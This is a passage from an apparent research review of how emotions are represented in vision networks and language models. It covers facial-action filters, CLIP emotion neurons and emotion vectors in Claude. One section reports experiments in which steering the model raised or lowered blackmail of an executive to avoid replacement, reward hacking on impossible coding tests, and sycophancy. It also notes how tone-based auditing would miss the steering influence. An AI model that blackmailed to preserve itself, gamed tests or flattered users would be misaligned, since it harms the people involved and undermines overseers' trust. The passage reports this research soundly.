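Here *q*ᵢ is the share of images with the AU whose activation falls in range *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the share of images without it. The sum is zero if the AU makes no difference to the filter's activation, and it grows as the activations of the two groups diverge. One filter had its largest value for AU 9, which wrinkles the nose, and three had their largest for AU 12, which pulls up the lip corners. In most cases, the AU with the largest value matched the part of the face shown in the pictures.

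Khorrami and colleagues called this experiment preliminary. It covered ten filters they had selected from 256, and the ten images behind each picture could have come from as few as four recordings, since three frames of each were nearly the same. A deeper problem is that the expressions were posed, so movements in the same pose appear together. AU 25 (parted lips) and AU 27 (a mouth stretched wide open) both scored highly for a filter that responded to the "O" of a surprised mouth. The experiment cannot show whether that filter detects an open mouth or the whole surprised pose. Photographs of people yawning or singing would help separate the two.

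The evidence therefore links the filters only to muscle movements. It also links the network's final answers to named facial configurations, because those answers match the expressions people posed.

### Selective units in untrained networks

Filters for smiles are not very surprising in a network trained on emotion labels, but Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in untrained networks. They gave AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to the other images, by a margin that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

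The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, so about 43 of them might pass this test by chance. Baek and colleagues found that an average of 250 units passed across 100 random networks. These units also responded more to new faces than to other objects, and a simple classifier could detect faces from their activity.

Each unit in a random network combines edges and patches of light arbitrarily. Among tens of thousands of combinations, a few happen to match the coarse layout of a face. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 kinds of object, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Most of these units responded to objects with simple, distinctive shapes. Training on images without recognisable faces weakened the selectivity for faces. After training on images that included faces, the network had fewer face-selective units than the random network, but those units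 were more selective.

This evidence does not address even the first of the four links, because it concerns faces rather than facial expressions. But it shows that a unit can respond selectively to a category the network has never learned.

### Expression units in a network trained to identify people

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, looked for units that respond to facial expressions in VGG-Face, a network trained to tell 2,622 people apart using more than two million photographs with no expression labels. They showed the network images of 104 other people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

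For each of the 100,352 units in the last convolutional layer, they used an analysis of variance, which tests whether average responses differ between groups by more than chance would explain. A unit counted as expression-selective if its response differed between expressions (*p* ≤ 0.01) but not between people (*p* > 0.01). This left 1,259 units. To find out which expression each one preferred, they calculated a *tuning value*:

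*T*ₖ = (*m*ₖ − *m*) / *s*

Here *m*ₖ is the unit's average response to expression *k*, *m* is its average response to all the images, and *s* is the standard deviation of its responses. Almost every selected unit preferred a single expression.

A classifier that used these units identified 77 per cent of the expressions correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. That score overstates its accuracy because the researchers had used the same photographs to choose the units. On a different collection of posed expressions, the classifier scored 68 per cent and human participants scored 73 per cent.

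Zhou and colleagues then counted how often the classifier and the participants gave each wrong answer for each expression, and found a rank correlation of .48 between the two sets of errors. Both confused fear with surprise, for example, and mistook disgust for anger. On photographs from AffectNet, the collection of labelled images from the internet, accuracy fell to 30 per cent for the classifier and 47 per cent for the participants, and the correlation between their errors was .27.

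A classifier can make mistakes similar to people's without processing faces the way they do. Zhou and colleagues point out that fearful and surprised faces may simply look alike, and that an analysis of raw pixels can also produce human-like errors. So they blended pairs of expressions in small steps, such as from fully happy to fully angry. People tend to see the faces in such a series as happy up to a fairly sharp boundary and angry after it. The classifier's answers followed a similar S-shaped curve in all seven series.

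This is better evidence of human-like perception, but the curve could have a simpler cause. The curve shows the share of faces that the classifier called angry at each step. That share would rise sharply if most faces crossed the classifier's threshold near the middle, even if the units' activity changed steadily from happy to angry. This would happen in any network that separated the two expressions well.

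The researchers ran the same tests on two controls with almost the same architecture, one trained to recognise objects and one with random weights.

| Network | Selective units | Accuracy on AffectNet | Correlation with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to identify people | 1,259 | 30% | .27 |
| Trained to recognise objects | 835 | 23% | .00 |
| Random weights | 644 | 22% | .02 |

Both control networks had hundreds of "expression-selective" units. At a threshold of 1 per cent, about 1,000 of the 100,352 units would pass the expression test by chance even if none responded to expressions, although the rule about identity would exclude some. The counts alone are therefore almost no evidence of expression units, even for VGG-Face. The control networks' units did carry a little information, since they did better than the 17 per cent expected from guessing, but their errors did not resemble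 people's and their responses to blended faces changed more gradually.

*Challenging the Classical View* used a stricter test, in which classifiers had to name expressions in photographs taken from an angle absent from their training. Classifiers using features from an untrained network performed close to chance, so the information found in such features may not be enough to recognize expressions from a new angle.

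A researcher who had studied only the random network could have reported units for anger and fear, each with a statistically significant preference for one expression. The comparison with people distinguishes VGG-Face from the random network and extends the evidence to the third link, an observer's inference. Participants had to choose one of six words for each face, so the comparison covers only how people label faces when given those options and provides no evidence about what the posers felt.

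### One label and two sets of movements

Even if a unit passes all these tests and researchers can confidently call it an "angry" unit, the name may reveal little about what the unit responds to. Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*. They trained the same kind of network on two collections of posed photographs, one from Sweden and one from Japan, each containing the six basic expressions and a neutral face.

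The researchers started with AlexNet trained on objects, froze its convolutional layers and replaced the rest. The final layer had seven output units, one for each label. They used photographs of 60 people from each collection: 40 people for training, eight for monitoring the training and 12 for the final test. They converted the photographs to grey, matched their brightness and contrast, and masked everything outside the face. They trained 40 networks on each collection, varying the random starting weights and the division of the people.

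| Training photographs | Accuracy on Swedish faces | Accuracy on Japanese faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Japanese | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give 0.14. The networks seemed equally good at recognising emotions when tested only on the collection they were trained on, but they made systematic mistakes on the other collection. The Swedish-trained networks often called neutral and angry Japanese faces sad, and seldom called any face happy. The Japanese-trained networks rarely chose "sad" for Swedish faces.

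Inagaki and colleagues tested what each output unit responded to by generating a neutral face with software and adding one AU at a time, in 11 steps from absent to full strength. They subtracted the unit's response to the neutral face, so a positive value meant that the movement made the label more likely and a negative value meant less likely. With 20 AUs, this gave a profile of 220 responses for each unit.

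The profiles of units with the same name were fairly similar for "happy" (a correlation of .71) and "surprised" (.69). The correlations were lower for "disgusted" (.49), "fearful" (.39), "neutral" (.25) and "sad" (.18). The correlation for "angry" was .12, which was not reliably different from zero.

Both "angry" units responded positively to AU 4, the lowered brow, which is also the only movement shared by the two published lists of AUs for anger compared earlier. But AU 22, which pushes the lips forward into a funnel, made the Swedish-trained networks more likely to answer "angry" and the Japanese-trained ones less likely.

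The "sad" units had the opposite pattern, with AU 22 counting against sadness in the Swedish-trained networks and for it in the Japanese-trained ones. The two results are probably connected, because a classifier learns what distinguishes each label from the others. If funnelled lips are typical of sad faces in a collection, they become evidence against anger. An "angry" unit may therefore differ between collections because the sad faces differ, even if the angry faces are alike.

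The profiles also helped to explain the mistakes. Across the 49 pairs of labels, Inagaki and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse labels more often on the unfamiliar collection when their profiles were more similar (rank correlations of .59 and .49). For example, the Swedish-trained "sad" unit had a similar profile to the Japanese-trained "angry" unit, and the Swedish-trained networks tended to label angry Japanese faces as sad.

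Measuring tuning by adding one AU at a time cannot reveal a unit that responds only to two movements together, such as lowered brows with pressed lips. The test face's skin texture also came from an average of the Swedish women's photographs, so the Japanese-trained networks may have responded differently to a Japanese face.

### Culture or the way the photographs were made?

Inagaki and colleagues think the differences reflect how people in Sweden and Japan express emotions. Research on people gives this some support. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) reports that people in East Asia often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western countries do. The networks only partly fit this pattern, because the "surprised" and "disgusted" units were among the most similar in the two groups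 of networks.

The differences may also come from how each team made its collection. The teams could have instructed or coached their posers differently, or had different rules about which photographs to keep. If one studio routinely asked for pushed-out lips in an angry face, for example, that would look like a national difference.

Inagaki and colleagues did rule out some problems. Training on everyone in each collection instead of 60 people left the profiles almost unchanged, with correlations of at least .967. Human ratings suggested that the expressions were moderately intense in both collections. Unlike many others, the collections also have the same seven categories and equal numbers of each. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) found that some collections lack fear, anger or a neutral face, and that one has only seven images of disgust. *Modeling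 Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (2025) notes that subjective labels and demographic imbalance complicate comparisons between cultures in large internet collections.

But Inagaki and colleagues had only one collection from each country, so they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the country or from the team that made the collection. They could find out by training networks on two Japanese collections made by different teams, then testing each network on the other collection's photographs. If accuracy stayed near 0.75, culture would be the better explanation of the original drop. If it fell to 0.45, differences in how teams make their collections would be enough to explain the drop.

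The results for VGG-Face offer some indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues fitted their classifier to posed photographs from Sweden and the United States, and it still scored 68 per cent on posed photographs from the Netherlands. So a change of laboratory does not necessarily ruin performance when the cultures are similar. The score fell to 30 per cent on AffectNet, where the photographs and the labelling method were both very different. Changing how researchers collect and label faces can evidently lower the score as much as changing the country from Sweden to Japan.

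Brooks and colleagues instead used the same images in all six countries they studied. Differences between countries therefore cannot come from different sets of original photographs, although they may still come from translation or from how people use rating scales.

Whichever explanation is right, Inagaki and colleagues' evidence goes no further than the second link. Their networks were more accurate than the people who had helped to validate the collections, who scored 0.72 on the Swedish faces and 0.62 on the Japanese ones. But the labels recorded which expression each person had been asked to pose, and the networks had been trained on hundreds of examples of how people in that collection posed them, so their higher accuracy does not mean that they were better at recognising emotions.

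### Emotion neurons in CLIP

A network trained on captions can learn about emotions from much more than faces. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. One part of it processes images and another processes text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined neurons near the end of the image part. They looked at the photographs and pictures of English words that activated each neuron most, and at artificial images generated to activate it, then named the neuron by hand.

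Dozens of neurons seemed to respond to emotions or similar states. A "happiness" neuron responded to smiles and also to an image of the word "joy". A "surprise" neuron responded to "OMG!" and to faces that were mostly covered. A "creativity" neuron responded to art studios. Goh and colleagues counted creativity as an emotion partly because some lists of emotions include it.

Another neuron, which Goh and colleagues named the "mental illness" neuron, did not fit any ordinary emotion category. It responded most strongly to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces. Sports and music events reduced its activity. Goh and colleagues sorted images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. At low and middle levels of activity, it mostly responded to common negative feelings such as sadness. Someone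 who knew only its name might therefore mistake its response to a picture of a tired commuter for a sign of mental illness.

English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked how the model represents the rest. If *x* is the list of image activations and *t* is the list for a piece of text, CLIP's score for how well they match is approximately

*x*ᵀ*Wt* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*t*‖)

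where *W* is a fixed table of weights. For a given text, *Wt* is a list with one weight for each image neuron, which shows how much that neuron counts towards a match. The researchers calculated these lists for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", then looked for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others. They took the emotion words from the feeling wheel of the therapist Gloria Willcox, a diagram that helps people to name what they feel.

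Goh and colleagues described emotion words as combinations of neurons in CLIP. "Jealous" combined a neuron for success with one for grumpiness, and "bored" combined relaxation with grumpiness. To check their method, they raised the activity of the most important neuron for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image. As expected, this increased the match with the emotion word. But some combinations had more to do with stereotypes than with feelings. "Confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture.

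When Goh and colleagues summarised the weights for all the emotion words with two factors, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven factors, they nearly recovered a well-known grouping of emotions into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, except that a group related to affection replaced disgust. These results only weakly support either scheme as a theory of emotion, because people chose the list of words and CLIP learned from captions by people who use those words in similar ways.

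The pattern may also be peculiar to CLIP. *Barycentric Guidance* (2026) applied a similar analysis to several models' text encoders, using phrases such as "a portrait photo of a happy face". Valence and arousal were again the two main dimensions in different versions of CLIP, but not in T5 or QwenVL. A psychologist who studied only CLIP might have mistaken this result for a general property of emotion language.

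Goh and colleagues cautioned that the neurons they studied respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match the mental state of anyone in the picture, partly because facial expressions are unreliable. Their evidence therefore shows only what people who write captions associate with an emotion. These associations do not always involve a face, since the "happiness" neuron can respond to a faceless poster with the word "joy" on it.

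### Units shared by faces and voices

Newer models process images, speech and text together, and researchers can test them by changing the activity of particular neurons. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) did this for speech. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, extended the work to faces in three models, using AffectNet images labelled anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral.

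For each neuron, the researchers counted how often it was active for each emotion and calculated the gap between the highest and second-highest rates. For each emotion, they selected the set of neurons with the largest gaps, which made up 0.5 per cent of the total. They then tested the models on other faces, either switching a set off or multiplying its activity by 1.5.

The effects were largest in Gemma-4-12B-it, a model from Google. Switching off the neurons for an emotion reduced accuracy on faces with that label from 60 to 35 per cent on average, and amplifying them raised it to 77 per cent. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Switching off neurons selected using speech also reduced accuracy on faces labelled with the matching emotion, by 18 percentage points in Gemma and by five and seven in the other two models.

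These experiments show that the neurons help to produce the models' answers, which the studies of filters and tuning could not establish. It is less clear what the neurons do. If a set of neurons only made the model more likely to answer "anger", amplifying it would raise accuracy on angry faces and lower it on the others, which is what Zhao and colleagues found. They made the models answer with a letter and shuffled the options, so the neurons cannot just be favouring a particular letter. But they accept that some of the later neurons may combine evidence from the face with a decision about the category.

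The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is also limited to what observers inferred. AffectNet's labels record what annotators saw in a face, and the researchers selected neurons using only images on which the model agreed with the label. The overlap between faces and voices is convergent evidence of the kind Campbell and Fiske recommended, because the two inputs are so different. But both tasks offered the same five answers, so the neurons may share only the categories the researchers supplied.

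## How are emotion concepts located in language models?

Researchers can have a language model write its own labelled examples of emotions, whereas vision networks learn about emotions from photographs that people have labelled or captioned. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and extracted a direction in its activations for each of 171 emotion words. In tests, adding or subtracting some of these directions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheated at programming tasks.

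### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The procedure starts with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every combination of word and topic, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. Using the same topics for every emotion is an important control because, if the angry stories were mostly about neighbours and the sad ones about funerals, a direction for anger might actually represent neighbours.

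Sofroniew and colleagues then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations at each layer. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token (a word or word fragment) onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for each emotion *e* to get one list of numbers, *m*ₑ. They subtracted *m*, the mean of all 171 lists, from each *m*ₑ. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction.

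The resulting directions sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected the model's activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues and calculated their *principal components*. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The researchers kept enough components to account for half the variation in the neutral text, then removed the part of each emotion's direction that lay along them:

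*v*ₑ = *d*ₑ − Σₖ (*d*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ, where *d*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

Here *p*ₖ is the *k*th neutral component, with length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The final list, *v*ₑ, is the *emotion vector*.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the list only three words, with averages of (9, 4) for "angry", (−1, 2) for "calm" and (−2, 3) for "sad". The overall mean is (2, 3), so *d* for "angry" is (7, 1). If neutral text varies mainly along (0.6, 0.8), the part of *d* in that direction has length 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves an "angry" vector of (4, −3). Two passages with activations of (5, 0) and (8, 4) differ only along the neutral direction, so both have an "angry" reading of 20.

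Subtracting *m* makes every vector depend on the whole list of words. If all 171 words had named unpleasant states, the mean would have included their general unpleasantness, and subtracting it would have removed this from the "angry" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues call the words diverse but give no rule for choosing them. The list includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", as well as states that many people would not call emotions, such as "sleepy" and "stubborn". It doesn't include "disappointed", "curious" or "determined".

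### What the model wrote

Each of these stories is labelled with the emotion the model was instructed to convey, rather than one a reader judged it to express. The model had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, tone of voice, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a vector cannot simply be a detector for the word "angry".

The stories are often conventional. In the random samples that Sofroniew and colleagues published, angry characters shatter a mug, rip up a folder and kick over a toolbox, and nervous ones wipe their palms on their jeans. In four of the five stories about surprise, someone's mouth falls open, which matches the proposed prototype for that emotion. The stories show how writers signal emotions to readers, much as posed photographs show what people think an emotion looks like.

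Using the same topics for every emotion also cannot remove the circumstances that typically go with an emotion. In a "desperate" story on the topic of someone finding their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, the man's rent cheque has bounced and he has come to pawn his headphones. "Bankrupt" was among the five words whose likelihood the "desperate" vector increased most. Financial ruin may well be part of most people's concept of desperation, but a vector built this way will respond to some extent to the ruin as well as to the feeling.

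The researchers checked the stories by reading ten for each of 30 emotions, or about 0.15 per cent of the total. They do not report how many people read them or how well the readers agreed. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) generated a new set of 205,200 stories with the same model and instructions, coded a sample of the same size, and judged that 298 of the 300 stories clearly depicted the intended emotion. Hollowell's check used only one coder, so it has no agreement figure either. It is also an easy test to pass, because a story that clearly depicts "scared" may depict "afraid" equally well, and nobody had to pick the right word out of 171.

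The method is partly circular because the same model writes the stories and reads them. If Claude had an odd idea of indignation, it would write odd stories about indignant people, and the vector would reflect that idea. This is fine if the aim is to find Claude's own concept of indignation, but it matters if someone takes the vector to represent indignation as people understand it. Researchers can partly avoid the circularity by testing the vectors on text that people wrote, giving Claude's stories to a different model, or starting from human labels, and they have tried all three.

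### Testing the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first applied the vectors to large collections of documents and chatbot conversations, and found that the passages with the highest readings illustrated the matching emotions. They then wrote 12 messages from imaginary users, each meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. One user's dog had died that morning, and another had forgotten their mother's birthday. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. The "loving" vector rose for all 12 messages, even one from a user whose colleague had stolen credit for their work. The researchers took the readings just before the assistant's reply, so the readings probably reflect both the user's situation and the sympathetic answer the model was about to give.

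In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and wants help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 made no clear difference to the reading of the "terrified" vector in the early layers but increased it in the later ones. They interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation. Frightening words alone can't explain the increase, because the message is cheerful and only a number changed. The user's feelings can't explain it either, because the user is delighted.

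They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from appealing to criminal, and prompted the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs (64 × 63). They used the choices to calculate an *Elo score* for each activity, a rating borrowed from chess that rises with each win, especially against strong opponents. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

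The "blissful" reading on the words describing an activity correlated with the activity's Elo score at .71, and the "hostile" reading correlated at −.74. The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to the words for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that gains 212 points will win about 77 per cent of contests against a previously equal one, and an activity that loses 303 will win about 15 per cent.

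Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector on the model's preferences correlated at .85 with the vector's original correlation with those preferences. Vectors that predicted the model's choices therefore also influenced them. This does not show that each vector influenced choices by representing a distinct emotion, because the 35 emotion words ranged from very pleasant to very unpleasant, and a single good–bad direction shared by all the vectors could produce much the same pattern.

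### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The effects on misbehaviour were more specific. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version too often recognised that it was being evaluated.

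Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 per cent of the usual size of the activations raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

A general good–bad direction cannot explain all of the results, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction made blackmail less common. Adding anger at low strength increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's output contained fewer moral reservations about it.

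Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in *reward hacking*, where a model passes a task's tests without doing the task. They set seven programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. One required a program to add up a list of numbers faster than the computer could add them. The model sometimes cheated by checking whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, using a shortcut formula that would give the wrong answer for many other lists. Across the seven problems, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly added it.

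In the list problem, adding the "desperate" vector left no obvious trace of emotion in what the model wrote, and its reasoning looked orderly even as it chose to cheat. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters. An auditor who relied on the tone of the text would have missed the influence of the "desperate" vector, which is one reason the researchers suggest using such vectors to monitor models.

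The vectors also affected *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift.

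Steering shows how a model behaves when researchers push it in a certain direction, but not whether it would have moved that way by itself. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions with more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings. The relationship was imperfect and based on only six versions, but it suggests that the vectors play a part in the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers stress that the vectors are not the only cause.

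These experiments also do not show whether "desperate" is the best name for the direction that makes blackmail more likely. The 171 words did not include "determined" or "urgent", so the researchers had no vectors for those words to compare it with.

### Concepts without a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that each vector represents the broad concept of an emotion, because it responds to expressions of the emotion, to situations likely to evoke it and to people known to be feeling it. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that these concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They do not infer that the model feels anything. They also do not think emotions have a special status in the model, since the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness.

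The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. For eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, the researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message, just before the reply, and during the reply. Readings during the reply correlated at .87 with those just before it and at .59 with those at the end of the user's message.

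In dialogues, the researchers found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's emotion. Both sets worked the same way for users, the assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2, so the vectors are not specific to the assistant. A high "angry" reading may therefore reflect the anger of a character in a story the model is writing.

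As part of the search for a lasting emotional state, the researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers applied it to ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They also cautioned that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods would miss, since a language model can draw on earlier text whenever a character's emotion becomes relevant.

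In Adolphs's terms, this is evidence about emotion concepts, not emotional states or experiences. The vectors influence behaviour, which is one thing he expects of a state, but so far they seem to lack the persistence he also requires.

### Repeating the study in other models

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined how the 171 vectors relate to one another. They calculated the vectors' principal components and, for the 45 words that also appear in a 1977 study, compared each word's position on the first two components with the ratings people had given it in that study. The first component correlated with valence (pleasantness) at .81, and the second with arousal (excitement) at .66. Most attempts to repeat the work have focused on this result, because repeating it requires no access to Claude's activations.

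Hollowell tested the *base* version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Claude wrote the stories and Gemma read them, so one model no longer did both. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, then read both its own stories and the other's. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extended the first replication to six versions of Gemma 2, with three sizes each tested with and without assistant training.

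| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .72 | .67 |
| Five other Gemma 2 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .71 to .78 | .36 to .58 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | .72 | .17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | .76 | .45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | .79 | .21 |
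| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | .83 | .41 |

The figures for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B are the highest from any layer and use a different set of human ratings, so comparisons with the other models somewhat favor these two. Even so, valence clearly replicates. It appears in every model, whichever model wrote the stories, and doesn't depend on training as an assistant. Its location varies between models. In Apertus-8B it is almost absent from the first half of the layers and strong near the end, while in Gemma-4-E4B it peaks before the middle and then fades.

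Arousal is much less stable. Both of the smaller models showed it at least twice as strongly when they read stories by Gemma-4-E4B as when they read stories by Apertus-8B. Apertus-8B did worse on its own stories, so the difference can't be explained by each model understanding its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma-4-E4B writes with more variation in intensity and more physical signs of excitement. If so, a researcher who had used only the Apertus stories might have wrongly concluded that neither model represents arousal.

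The choice of layer also affects the results. In the smallest base version of Gemma 2, the correlation with arousal was .50 at one layer and .66 at the next. Hollowell had registered a prediction that this correlation would be stronger in larger models. It appeared to be, but in the base models nearly all of the increase disappeared when the smallest model was measured one layer later.

In Gemma 2 27B, the second component's correlation with arousal was .67, almost identical to Claude's figure. Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in the later layers and with all 171 words. With random subsets of 27 words, the typical correlation fell to .43, so whether arousal emerges as a main dimension depends partly on how many words the researcher uses.

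### Starting from human labels

Three teams used GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues' dataset of human-labeled Reddit comments, instead of model-written stories. This removes the circularity but reintroduces disagreement among raters.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each of 27 emotions. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, the first principal component of these differences correlated at up to .89 with the model's own valence ratings of the 27 emotion words, but no single component correlated above .54 with its arousal ratings. Fitting a combination of several components to the ratings raised the arousal correlation to .87. The results were similar when the team used human ratings in a later step.

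A fit to only 27 points can look better than it is. On about 44,700 English words that people had rated, the resulting directions correlated at .71 with valence but only .23 with arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, so a word on its own gives little indication of it.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured the distance between two emotions in a model by how accurately a classifier could tell their activations apart. They used these distances to map the emotions and compared the map with human ratings of valence and arousal. The two matched better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. But the study used only the comments for which the model, choosing from a list of emotions, agreed with the human label. These were about 19 per cent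 of the comments for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral, and they are likely to be the clearest and most conventional examples.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, asked whether emotion vectors contain much more than the difference between positive and negative. They extracted vectors for eight emotions from two small Qwen2.5 models, then found the direction that best separated positive from negative tweets and film reviews on average. Between 41 and 67 per cent of that direction lay within the space formed by the emotion vectors, compared with at most about 1 per cent for random spaces of the same size.

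Khan and colleagues also removed the emotion directions while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell further than when they removed an equal amount of activity in random directions, by an extra 2.4 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. For film reviews, the extra drops were about half a point and not statistically reliable. They conclude that the emotion directions matter for these judgements, but that plain sentiment could explain why.

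### What the match with human ratings shows

The agreement with human ratings is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. In the 1977 study, people rated words on questionnaires. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over stories that did not contain those words, without directing the model or the analysis toward valence or arousal. Methods this different would be unlikely to produce the same ordering of 45 words by chance.

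But both methods measure what emotion words mean to people who use them. Their agreement supports the claim that the vectors represent emotion concepts, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the model has emotional states. It also doesn't show that valence and arousal are the basic ingredients of human emotion, which psychologists still dispute. People write about pleasant and unpleasant things in different words, so a system that learned only those writing habits could reproduce much of the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising and expect that a much simpler model of word meaning would give a similar one.

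Hollowell tested this idea using *embeddings*, the fixed lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. A token's embedding is the same in every context. Hollowell averaged the embeddings over the stories, which ignores word order, and built emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way. In Gemma 2 27B, the correlation with valence was already .48, compared with .72 two-thirds of the way through the network. The correlation with arousal was only .18, compared with .67.

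Word choice alone could therefore account for much of the match for valence but little of the match for arousal, so the network must work out arousal from how the words fit together. This makes arousal the more interesting result, although it replicates less well. A model can learn even arousal from text, because how people combine words is part of how they use them.

A second check also showed how well word choice alone can identify emotions. Hollowell found that a simple rotation and rescaling could map the emotion vectors of one Gemma model onto those of another, with nearly every emotion landing closest to its own counterpart even when it was left out of the fit. This is weaker evidence for a shared structure of emotion concepts than it appears, because simple word counts from stories on half of the topics could be matched with the right emotion in stories on the other half about 88 per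 cent of the time, and the models' vectors did about as well on the same test.

Valence and arousal also provide little evidence about whether individual vectors are labelled correctly. The first two components together account for about 41 per cent of the variation among Claude's vectors. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so swapping the names of those two vectors would hardly change the correlations with human ratings. To show that a vector represents desperation rather than fear, researchers need discriminant evidence, such as the different effects that the "desperate", "angry" and "nervous" vectors had on blackmail.

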